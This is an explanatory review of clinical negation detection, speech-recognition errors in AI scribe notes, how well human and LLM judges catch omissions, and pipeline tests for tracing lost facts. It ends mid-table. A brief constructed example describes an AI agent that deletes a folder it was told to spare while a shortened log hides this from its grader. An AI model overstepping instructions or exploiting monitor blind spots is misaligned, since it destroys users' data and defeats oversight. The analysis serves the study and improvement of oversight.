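Negation detection is the task of deciding whether a text affirms or denies a finding it mentions. The best-known program for it is NegEx, a short set of rules that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, designed to be easy to add to other software. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, describe a later version. It would process the sentence "No fever but has cough" as follows:

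1. **Find the medical terms.** Other software matches the text against a medical vocabulary and marks "fever" and "cough".
2. **Find a trigger.** The program searches for negating phrases and finds "no". It skips phrases that only look like negation, such as "no increase" or "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria.
3. **Set the scope.** Negation scope is the stretch of text that a negating word applies to. NegEx allows about five words, while ConText goes to the end of the sentence. Either way, the scope at first includes both "fever" and "cough".
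4. **Stop at a terminating word.** "But" ends the scope, which now covers only "fever".
5. **Assign the labels.** The program marks fever as denied. Cough keeps the default label, affirmed.

The 2001 version had no terminating words, so it would have marked both symptoms as denied. It made this kind of mistake with "no cyanosis and positive edema", where the patient did have edema (swelling).

Some triggers come after the term, as in "pneumonia unlikely", so the program also searches in the other direction.

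The scope of a negation, meaning the words it applies to, is hard to determine because it can depend on what the words mean. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have the same grammar, but the first negates the infection and the second implies that the patient has one. In the 2001 test, only 58% of the terms that NegEx marked as negated because of the word "not" were actually negated.

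ConText also uses this method to determine who has a condition and when. It assumes that a condition is recent and belongs to the patient unless a trigger shows otherwise. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", it assigns the heart failure (CHF) to the mother but not the chest pain, because "patient" and "presents" end the scope of "mother". It marks the fever in "return if she develops fever" as hypothetical. A recognizer that drops "mother" or "if" therefore also puts a false condition in the patient's record, even though no negation has changed.

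### The original accuracy figures

Recall is the share of true denials that a program finds, and precision is the share of its reported denials that are correct. The same measures apply to ConText's other labels, which mark conditions as historical, hypothetical or someone else's.

| Program and task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older rule: negate everything up to the end of the sentence (2001) | 88.3% | 68.4% |
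| NegEx, negation (2001) | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| ConText, negation (2007) | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| ConText, hypothetical | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| ConText, historical | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| ConText, someone other than the patient | 50.0% | 100% |

The NegEx test used 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of two intensive care units in Pittsburgh. The researchers chose half of them because they contained a trigger phrase and half because they didn't, so the figures don't describe ordinary text exactly. The five-word limit explains part of the lower recall, since doctors often deny a long list of symptoms with a single "no". Listing "versus" as a negating word lowered precision, because all 16 of the denials it produced were wrong. Without it, precision would have been 89%.

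ConText did much better on negation with nearly the same rules, but its task was probably easier. The test covered only 55 conditions, mostly respiratory, in 90 emergency department reports. The surrounding software had already handled some negations, for example by recording "afebrile" as a denied fever. The figure for other people's conditions comes from only eight mentions, of which ConText found four.

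### Notes from other hospitals

Figures like these led many developers to consider negation detection solved. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) disagreed in *Negation's Not Solved* after testing detectors on four collections of medical text. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

The NegEx test set comes from Pittsburgh, where the program's developers worked. The i2b2 collection contains notes from three hospital groups, including Pittsburgh's. SHARP consists of radiology and breast cancer notes from two other organisations, and MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with encyclopaedia articles and doctors' questions. The learned detector in the table is a classifier trained on labelled examples.

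| Detector | NegEx test set | i2b2 | MiPACQ | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unmodified | 95.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Learned, trained on the other three collections | 69.9 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Learned, trained on the same collection | – | 93.6 | 73.6 | 93.5 |

NegEx scored 33 points lower on SHARP than on its home collection. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because SHARP's test set has only 48 denied findings. But the learned detector also did much worse on SHARP and i2b2 when it had no training examples from the collection being tested.

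Adding training data from other sources didn't reliably help. A detector trained only on i2b2 scored 95.4 on the NegEx test set, perhaps because both contain notes from Pittsburgh, but adding SHARP and MiPACQ to its training data lowered the score to 69.9. When the test sets were SHARP and MiPACQ, a fifth of the i2b2 training data worked about as well as all of it.

The collections define negation differently, which is part of the problem. The i2b2 annotators counted "afebrile" as a denied fever, while the others didn't because the sentence has no separate negating word. A detector can therefore lose points for following another hospital's rules. Wu and colleagues also gave every detector a correct list of the findings in each text, whereas a system in actual use has to find them itself and will miss some.

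Performance can also vary within a single hospital's documents. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites an evaluation on pathology reports in which NegEx's precision ranged from 84% in one section to 19% in another. Developers should therefore test a detector on each type of document and section it will process before relying on it.

### Language models

Language models depend less on hand-written triggers, but older ones were not clearly better at detecting negation. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on the i2b2 notes in *Beyond Negation Detection*. On denied findings, GPT-4o scored 0.891 and NegEx 0.897, while commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft scored 0.788 and 0.761. A much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on i2b2 examples scored 0.975.

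The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells the winning software, and the training gave their model the same home advantage that Wu and colleagues found. They had also replaced medical terms in the notes sent to GPT-4o, because the licence forbids sharing the originals with cloud services, and this may have lowered its score. NegEx's score is too high because it leaves out 616 of the 2,594 denied findings (24%). The software never matched these to a medical term, so NegEx could have caught at most 76% of all the denials.

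Newer models do better. Weng and colleagues asked three of them to delete the negative passages from 1,200 radiology reports, then checked whether each mention of twelve alert words, such as "fracture", had been kept or deleted correctly. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. Three small, older models trained on 4,200 labelled reports scored slightly higher, at 0.982 to 0.985. One of them processed the test set for about a cent, compared with nearly $22 for GPT-5.3 Chat.

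Shorthand was harder for some models. Gemma 4 caught 97% of denials in ordinary sentences but 82% of those in symbols or telegraphic style. GPT-5.3 Chat caught 99% and 97%, respectively, though the researchers had developed the prompt with that model. None of the alert words in the test set had a negative prefix, so the results don't show how well the models handle words like "afebrile". All the reports came from one hospital group, so the study doesn't test how well the models work on reports from elsewhere.

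Older or smaller models have done worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini correctly answered only 31.6% of the questions about clinical guidelines whose correct answer was "No". It answered that a treatment gave additional benefit, although the guideline stated that the treatment "provides no added benefit". *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports that, without extra training, two general-purpose models were unreliable on negation in German emergency notes, while a small model trained for the task did well.

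Even correctly detected negation is lost if a later stage discards the label. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, points out that many systems that fetch passages from a patient's record for a language model do this, so "patient denies" and "patient has" look alike. Stinard built a system that keeps the labels, but this did not raise overall accuracy until the system also chose records according to the type of question. With both changes, it answered 8.8 percentage points more questions correctly than a standard search-based system. That figure is rough because it comes from automatic keyword scoring, and a review found 56% of the automatically generated reference answers defective. Stinard also designed both the system and the test.

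### What a detector does with a damaged transcript

Nearly all of these studies used written notes or reports. Transcript errors can disrupt each of the five steps, as these constructed variations on the earlier sentence show. The labels are those ConText's rules would give.

| Text the detector receives | Fever | Cough | Error in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever but has cough. | Denied | Affirmed | None |
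| Fever but has cough. | Affirmed | Affirmed | Trigger missing |
| No fever has cough. | Denied | Denied | Terminating word missing |
| No. Fever but has cough. | Affirmed | Affirmed | Extra sentence break |
| No fever but has coffee. | Denied | Not found | Medical term misheard |

No detector can find a trigger that is missing from the text, though a language model might flag "Fever but has cough" as odd. It has a better chance of interpreting "No fever has cough" correctly, because a reader who knows English can work out where the negation should end.

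Rule-based detectors rely heavily on sentence breaks. In dictation, the speech recognizer must infer these breaks unless the doctor says "full stop". If it misses the break in "No fever. Has cough.", the detector applies the negation to the cough as well. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, found that NegEx and the related program NegBio also had trouble with numbers and punctuation in written text, and could not use information from neighbouring sentences.

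That last limit makes such programs a poor fit for conversation even when the transcript is perfect. If a doctor asks "Any fever?" and the patient says "No", the medical term and its trigger are in different sentences, so the program would leave fever with its default label, affirmed. To test a detector on consultations, researchers therefore need one that can connect a question with its answer.

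If "cough" is misheard as "coffee", the detector never assigns it a label, and the cough disappears from the results. A study that scores only the terms its software found will not count this as an error.

Few researchers have tested negation detection on the output of a speech recognizer. Du and colleagues came close in 2019, when they trained models to extract symptoms from primary care conversations, along with whether the patient had experienced each one. Models trained on human transcripts did worse on recognizer output, which had a word error rate of about 20%. But the study scored symptom and status together, so the combined score doesn't distinguish symptoms the models missed from those whose status they reversed. The task was also hard for people. The professional scribes who labelled the conversations agreed with a kappa of only 0.4, largely because patients describe symptoms vaguely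 and the scribes chose different labels or stretches of text. The study is too old to indicate how current systems perform.

### Comparing two transcripts

A detector can also measure the errors that a recognizer introduces. The evaluator runs the detector on the reference transcript and the ASR transcript, then counts the findings whose labels differ. Jiang and colleagues' negation error rate in *Beyond WER* works this way, except that it counts consultations with at least one mismatched finding.

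Some mismatches come from the detector rather than the recognizer. Suppose that the detector mislabels a share e of findings, and that its mistakes on the two transcripts are independent. It will then report a false mismatch whenever it is wrong about exactly one of them:

f = 2e(1 − e)

If the recognizer really reverses a share r of the findings, the share of mismatches that the evaluator observes is

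m = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)f

Suppose the recognizer reverses ten of 1,000 findings, and the detector is right 97% of the time, about as accurate as ConText was in 2007. Then f, the share of unchanged findings that are wrongly flagged, is 5.8%. The detector flags about nine of the ten real reversals, along with 58 findings whose meaning never changed. The evaluator therefore sees a mismatch rate of 6.7%, although the true reversal rate is 1%.

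Results are usually better than this in practice because the mistakes are not independent. A rule-based detector gives the same label to the same sentence every time, so its mistakes cancel out wherever the two transcripts are identical. Suppose the wording differs for only 200 of the 1,000 findings, made up of the ten reversals and 190 harmless changes, such as a different spelling or a missing "the". If the detector's mistakes are independent on those 200, it produces about 11 false flags and still finds nine real reversals. The observed rate is now 2%, and nearly half of the flags are real. A language model that labels the same text differently on different runs would lose some of this advantage.

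Counting whole consultations makes the noise look much larger. The 11 false flags amount to 1.1% of findings. The emergency department reports in the ConText test had 18 findings each on average. If a consultation also had 18 and the false flags were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁸ ≈ 18%

So a detector with this error rate would flag 18% of consultations even if the recognizer never reversed a finding, which is close to the 19% that Jiang and colleagues measured on clean audio. The mismatches they found may still be real, since their detector may have been better and their consultations different. But they define the measure without naming a detector or giving its error rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the 19% came from speech recognition.

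An evaluator can estimate the noise floor by having two people transcribe the same recordings, resolving any differences in meaning, and running the detector on both versions. Any mismatch it flags is then a false alarm. This estimate will be too low if the two people differ less in their wording than a person and a recognizer do, which they may. Having someone read the flagged pairs also helps, and in the second example that means checking about 20 findings instead of 1,000. The reader would still miss the reversals that the detector failed to flag and any symptom that the recognizer had turned into "coffee".

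## Would a human reviewer or an automated judge notice?

Suppose the recognizer drops the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the scribe's draft then says "Patient reports a larger circular rash". Whether anyone notices the error depends mostly on what they compare the draft with.

| Check | What the reviewer compares the note with | Result for the rash |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript check | The transcript, "I see that larger circular rash" | The note passes |
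| Source check | The original recording or document | The reviewer finds the error by playing that sentence |
| Memory check | What the doctor remembers hearing | The doctor finds the error by remembering the denial |

A transcript check can even favour the wrong note. If the doctor remembers the denial and corrects the draft to "no circular rash", a program that compares the note with the transcript should report a contradiction.

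Transcript checks are still useful for finding mistakes that a language model makes when it writes the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Such rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash.

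The researchers used the transcripts that came with the consultations, not text the scribes produced from the audio, so their audit could also catch recognition errors. A clinic that has only the scribe's own transcript can't do the same.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Initial Best Practices for Ambient Listening Technology for Clinical Documentation* (2025) recommends linking the summary to the original transcript. The link makes it quicker to check the note against the transcript, but a doctor who clicks on the rash will land on the transcript sentence that is missing its "don't", which seems to confirm the note.

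### How many errors clinicians catch

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients without the source document beside them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements.

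Reviewers miss many omissions even when they can see the source. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test covering 75 clinician reviews of AI-written medical summaries. Clinicians with the source text found 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 60.3% when software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2026 study in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with individual scores ranging from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier because the gaps were detectable from the report itself.

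There is also evidence that human reviewers remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which human editing removed most of the clinically significant errors from dictated notes. But professional transcriptionists, who could listen to the recording, did most of that editing. The study is good evidence for checking text against its source, but weaker evidence that a doctor reading an ambient scribe's draft will catch as many errors.

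Clinicians do read and edit AI drafts. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 41% of the 141 British doctors who used a scribe said they corrected nearly all of its documents, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. But an edit can fix the tone of a message and leave a wrong dose in place, so the number of edits doesn't measure how many errors clinicians catch.

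Doctors who check their own AI-generated notes for errors also find omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. The physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of the evaluated notes. They had been at the visits, so they could check the notes against their memories, but they could not report the omission of something they had forgotten.

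### Fluent wording, time pressure and delay

Some transcription errors are obvious even without the recording. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch-language scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. It also turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. "Hyperthyroidism" in place of "hypothyroidism" is much harder to spot because both are ordinary diagnoses.

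Fluent wording may also make reviewers less careful. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, gave Federal Practitioner his expert opinion that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language that can hide omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the concern as plausible but reports that the studies it found had not tested it directly.

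The review describes an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

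These radiologists could see the source, the mammogram itself, and wrong suggestions still misled them. But the suggestions were ratings rather than prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether good writing makes the problem worse. The researchers also set the error rate at 30% after the first ten images, so the results don't show how often doctors are misled in practice.

High workload and time limits make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a medical ethics paper. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who saw twenty patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Most doctors would be tempted to read faster, although the simulation doesn't show how many more errors they would miss.

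Delay mainly makes it harder for clinicians to check a draft against their memory of the visit. AMIA recommends that they review each draft before seeing the next patient. The advice comes from early experience with these products, and the guidance doesn't estimate how many errors it prevents. But it makes sense, because the physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study typically signed their notes about a day later, and by then a doctor may well have forgotten whether a particular patient mentioned or denied a rash.

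### Why automated judges miss omissions

People can't carefully check every note that a large health system produces, so developers also use language models as judges, which read the transcript and the note and report any problems. Judges are fairly good at checking statements that appear in a note. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

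For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same team built 500 pairs of notes to test whether judges also detect missing information. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The team tested eight simple judges, all using GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. The judges differed in whether they were prompted to check accuracy alone or also completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times.

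The main measure, paired discrimination, is the chance that a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting half:

D = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with two of the same prompts, scored higher but had a similar gap.

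The likely reason is that an omission leaves nothing to look up. A judge can check a false "takes metformin" by searching the transcript for metformin, but when a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing in the note prompts the judge to search for one. *AbsenceBench*, an earlier study the paper cites, found the same weakness outside medicine, even when models had both versions of a document. Inserting markers where text was missing recovered much of the lost performance. A judge of clinical notes can't use that remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are.

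Changing the prompt mostly changed how often the judges flagged notes. When the researchers asked one yes-or-no judge about completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged 40% of the notes with omissions, up from 10%, but also 32% of the clean notes, up from 9%.

### Turning a missing fact into a question

The researchers got better results by replacing "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions:

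1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact appears in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also found a single prompt that worked in a similar way. The prompt, written by an optimization program, instructed the model to list the facts before checking them. It was useful only when the researchers let the model reason at length. The table compares both methods with the best simple judges.

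| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| Best simple judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt detects more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, but it returns only a score. The separate checks identify the missing fact, so a doctor can check the allergy directly instead of rereading the whole note.

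The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a simple judge's paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when it had the list of facts, and a judge that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. With more reasoning, the simple judge reached 0.670 without the list, but the gap between omissions and false additions grew.

Detection also depends on how the system combines its verdicts. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average, so clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts and notes with omissions covered 92.9%. A threshold on that average that flagged 2.1% of clean notes caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging a note whenever the system judged any critical fact missing caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

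Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when a fact missing from one section of the note appears in another, such as in the assessment but not the examination findings. The separate checks caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. Both methods also work less well on real products. In a set of 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate checks flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no omissions, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%, though the audit may have missed omissions in some of them.

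The lead author works at Composo, and the team runs its own automated judge in production. A physician agreed with the separate checks on all ten notes where their results differed from the best simple judge's, but the physician was also an author.

A later detector, *OmitEHR* (2026), gives some independent evidence that better methods can find more omissions. Two clinicians reviewed its ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the candidates clinically meaningful, compared with 33.2% for a system built on a language-model judge. Both clinicians considered only 28.4% and 6.8% meaningful, respectively, so what counts as a meaningful omission is partly a matter of opinion.

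It isn't clear whether people share the automated judges' weakness with omissions. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, but *For the record* concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot.

### What happens when the transcript is wrong

The judges in these tests received the transcripts that came with the consultations, so the tests don't measure how recognition errors affect the judges. If a transcript had lost the "don't" from the rash sentence, a system that lists facts would probably include "patient sees a circular rash" and then find it in the false note. If the doctor had corrected the note, the system might flag the corrected note for leaving out a critical fact. If the recognizer had deleted a patient's "mm-hm", the list would omit that answer.

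An error that gets past review can also spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted AI-written content into older hospital records and had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses with no support elsewhere in the record passed into the summaries, and standard metrics did not detect the problem. A reviewer who checks such a summary against the record will find the diagnosis there.

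### Overseers outside medicine

Applying these clinical results to the oversight of other AI agents is an inference. The error rates probably won't carry over, because the tasks and readers differ, but the limit on a transcript check should, because it depends only on what the reviewer can see.

In the chained voice agents that OpenAI describes, the policy check reads the same transcript as the agent, so any speech recognition error affects both. The operator of an automated phone line usually hasn't heard the call, so unlike a doctor, they can't check the transcript against memory. Unless the agent asks the caller to confirm the request, someone has to listen to the recording to catch the error.

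A social worker who signs a transcribed account of a home visit, or a police officer who signs a transcribed interview, would be in much the same position as the doctor. Both were there and may remember what was said. A supervisor or court reading it months later has only the text, unless someone kept the audio.

The same problem can arise without speech, when software shortens an AI agent's log before anyone grades it. In a constructed example, a user writes, "Clear out the old reports, but don't touch the 2024 folder." The agent deletes everything. The software then shortens the log to "The user asked the agent to clear out the old reports, and it did so." A grader who sees only that version will conclude that the agent followed its instructions. Listing the facts first would help only if the list came from the full log, because the summary omits the exception.

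Outside medicine, there is some direct evidence that gaps in a record mislead automated judges. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four language models checked whether cited documents were still in force. With a publisher's complete record of which documents had been replaced, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. The researchers then removed some of the entries. For those documents, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had with only the texts and no record, and they usually didn't mention a problem.

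When a label warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges performed nearly as they had without the record, including in how often they raised false alarms. The fourth partly recovered. The result suggests that developers should tell a grader when a log has been shortened, although these judges were checking citations, which is not the same as grading an agent's behaviour.

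Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to when both depend on the same text. If one reviewer catches a share a of the errors, another catches a share b, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

s = (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a doctor catches a third of omissions and an automated judge catches 37%. About 42% then get past both. If the speech recognizer caused the omissions and the judge has only the recognizer's transcript, the judge catches almost none of them, and 67% get through. If a voice agent's two automated checks both use the faulty transcript, they miss nearly every such error.

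## How can a test show which stage lost the meaning?

When a clinical note reports a rash that the patient denied, the speech recognizer, the text normalizer or the language model could have caused the error, and each would need a different fix. A tester who has the recording can find the responsible stage by tracing individual facts from the audio through each stage to the note. The tester can also replace one stage's output with a correct version and measure how much the note improves.

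### Following facts through the pipeline

Fact tracing has four steps:

1. Run a set of recordings through the pipeline and save every intermediate text: the recognizer's plain output, the normalized text, the exact prompt that reached the language model, the draft note and the signed note.
2. List the atomic facts in each recording. An atomic fact is one separately checkable statement, such as "denies fever" or "takes 5 mg daily".
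3. Check each fact after every stage and mark it as preserved, changed or missing.
4. Record the stage where the fact first changed or disappeared, and whether the final note has it right.

People need to write the list from the audio, or at least check it against a human transcript, so that the recognizer's mistakes don't end up in the answer key. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft a list for each consultation from a human transcript. Physicians then corrected invented facts and added missing ones.

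A prompt in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a study of how clinical language models handle patients' own wording, is a decent starting checklist. It instructs a model to keep every number, every symptom whether present or denied, all drugs, past illnesses, operations and allergies, and all examination findings and laboratory results. A tester should also note who stated each fact, because speech recognizers label speakers as well as words. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that a wrong label can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. For example, "tender" is a symptom when a patient reports it, but an examination finding when a doctor says it after pressing on the spot.

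This constructed example traces four facts and one invention.

| In the recording | Recognizer's text | After normalization | Final note | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No circular rash | Circular rash | Circular rash | Circular rash | Recognition |
| Takes 2.5 mg daily | "two point five" | 25 mg | 25 mg | Normalization |
| Allergic to penicillin | Preserved | Preserved | Missing | Note writing |
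| Pain for two hours | "two days" | 2 days | 2 hours | Recognition |
| Nothing about metformin | Takes metformin | Takes metformin | Takes metformin | Recognition |

The duration of the pain is correct in the note because the doctor repeated it later in the visit, and the language model used the second mention. The data-processing inequality rules out recovering a fact from text that no longer contains it, but conversations often contain the same fact twice. The tester should still record the recognizer's error, since another doctor may not repeat the answer.

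Metformin isn't on the list of source facts, so tracing those facts forward won't find it. The tester has to check each statement in the note against the recording, then trace any unsupported statement back to the stage where it first appeared.

Many automated checks only work backward from the note and stop at the transcript, so they tend to miss omissions such as the penicillin allergy. For example, one judge prompt reproduced in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* has the model consider "each thing in the note that's worded differently from the transcript". *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) also breaks notes into atomic facts to test how well scribes withstand recognition errors.

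Attributing each lost fact to the first stage that changed it makes later stages look more reliable than they are. Suppose the recognizer loses 10 of every 100 facts and the language model omits a tenth of what it receives. The language model receives only 90 facts, so the tally shows ten losses for the recognizer and nine for the language model, although the two are equally unreliable. The language model would also have omitted some of the ten facts the recognizer lost, so a better recognizer would not save all ten.

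### Replacing one stage at a time

Stage substitution measures how much the final note would improve if one stage's output were correct. The tester runs the same recordings through the pipeline several times, keeps the language model the same, and swaps in a correct text at one point. The figures in this constructed example are the share of source facts that the final note gets right.

| | No normalizer | With normalizer |
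|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | 97% | 95% |
| ASR transcript | 93% | 90% |

The working pipeline, in the bottom right corner, gets 90% of the facts right. With a perfect transcript and no normalizer, 3% of the facts in the note are still wrong, and those errors come from the language model. The recognizer and the normalizer together account for the other seven percentage points.

The recognizer costs four points without the normalizer (97 − 93) and five with it (95 − 90). The normalizer costs two points on a reference transcript (97 − 95) and three on an ASR transcript (93 − 90). Added separately to a perfect text, the two stages would cost 4 + 2 = 6 points, one less than they cost together. The extra point is their interaction:

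90 − 93 − 95 + 97 = −1

An interaction like this could arise if the normalizer's rules fail on text that the recognizer has already damaged. For instance, if the recognizer puts a sentence break inside "two point five", a rule for decimals may no longer match. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If the recognizer has already left out "mm-hm", a normalizer that deletes it does no further harm.

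Because of the interaction, the order of substitution changes each stage's apparent share.

| Order of repair | Gain from the transcript | Gain from removing the normalizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript first | 90 → 95, 5 points | 95 → 97, 2 points | 7 points |
| Normalizer first | 93 → 97, 4 points | 90 → 93, 3 points | 7 points |

A team could therefore make either stage look one point worse by repairing it first. Averaging over the two orders, a rule that game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns 4.5 points to the recognizer and 2.5 to the normalizer. This divides the blame fairly, but a manager deciding what to fix next should compare the gains from each repair to the current pipeline, which are five points for a perfect transcript and three for dropping the normalizer. Those gains add up to eight points, more than the seven available, because one point is lost only when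 both faults are present, and either repair recovers it.

Two replaceable stages need four runs, three need eight, and ten need 1,024, so a tester with a long pipeline will have to group some stages. The tester must also decide what counts as a correct version of a stage. Removing the normalizer is a fair comparison only if the language model handles "two point five" as well as "2.5". Otherwise the tester should substitute text that a person has normalized correctly.

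A stage can even improve accuracy. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, the small model Llama 3.2 3B first rewrote each patient's account as a list of clinical facts and then answered from the list. This raised its overall accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over answering directly.

### Two substitution tests on real data

The Telugu benchmark *VākQA* contains 2,001 spoken quiz questions with correct transcripts and human translations into English. The researchers gave different versions of the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a Gemini judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

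| Version of the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu transcript | 3.63 |
| Telugu transcript from either of two recognizers | 3.40 or 3.09 |
| Human translation into English | 3.52 |
| Correct Telugu, machine-translated by Seamless | 2.74 |
| Recognizer's transcript, then machine translation | 2.44 to 2.80 |

Machine translation lowered the score far more than speech recognition did. Replacing Seamless's translations with human ones raised the score by 0.78, so English itself was not the main problem. A team that saw only the bottom row might have spent its money on a better speech recognizer.

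The human translations still lost a little meaning. A Telugu question about "our" country's first satellite implied India, and the model correctly answered Aryabhata. When given the English translation, it answered Sputnik. A tester who uses a correct version of a stage as the standard may therefore need to check what that version loses.

The researchers conclude that errors compound across the stages, which is likely, but the range in the bottom row doesn't establish it. One combination of recognizer and translator scored 2.80, higher than correct Telugu put through Seamless. The range covers two translators, and the better one probably explains that score. Testing whether errors compound requires the same translator in both rows.

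Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. When Gemini received the spoken question directly instead of the correct text, 21.2% of the answers got worse and 13.1% got better, but the average fell by only 0.35. A report on a clinical pipeline should give both percentages, because a note that gains one fact and loses an allergy is worse than before.

Jung and Choi ran the same recognizer's transcripts through four language models, which shows whether the loss from the recognizer's errors depends on the model that follows. They scored answers with F1, which here measures overlap with the correct answer. In the heaviest noise, the models kept 63% to 71% of their score on the correct question, so using a stronger model did not prevent the loss. The drops ranged from 19 to 30 points, and the model that did worst on correct text lost the fewest points because it had fewer right answers to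 lose. Whether two stages appear to interact can therefore depend on whether a tester measures losses in points or in proportions.

### The same consultations with and without noise

Jiang and colleagues applied the same logic to the audio in a June 2026 paper. They ran the same 272 simulated consultations with and without noise and kept every later stage the same. Whisper transcribed the audio, and a large Qwen3 model turned each transcript into a structured note with a three-level triage label for how urgently the patient needed care. Both models were set to always pick the most probable next token, to limit random variation between runs.

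The noise was either ambient sound from an office, a cafeteria and traffic, or other people talking. The researchers set how many decibels louder the patient and doctor were than the noise. At 15 dB, their speech had about 32 times the power of the noise, and at 5 dB about three times.

Their measures follow the damage from the transcript to the note:

- The negation error rate is the share of consultations with at least one finding whose negation differs between the recognizer's transcript and the human one.
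- Error propagation is the number of new errors in the note's atomic claims for every 100 extra word errors that the noise caused.
- Triage match is the share of consultations that keep the label they had with clean audio. A separate measure counts the patients to whom noise newly gave a label that was not urgent enough.
- The safety-critical error rate is the share of consultations in which noise added a false warning flag to the note, from a list of critical flags fixed in advance.
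- The unsafe rate is the share of notes that a GPT-5.2 judge scored 1 or 2 out of 5 against the physician-checked facts. A score of 2 means at least one error that could plausibly raise the risk to the patient, such as a wrong dose unit or a missing warning sign.

| Audio | WER | Negation error rate | Triage match | Unsafe notes |
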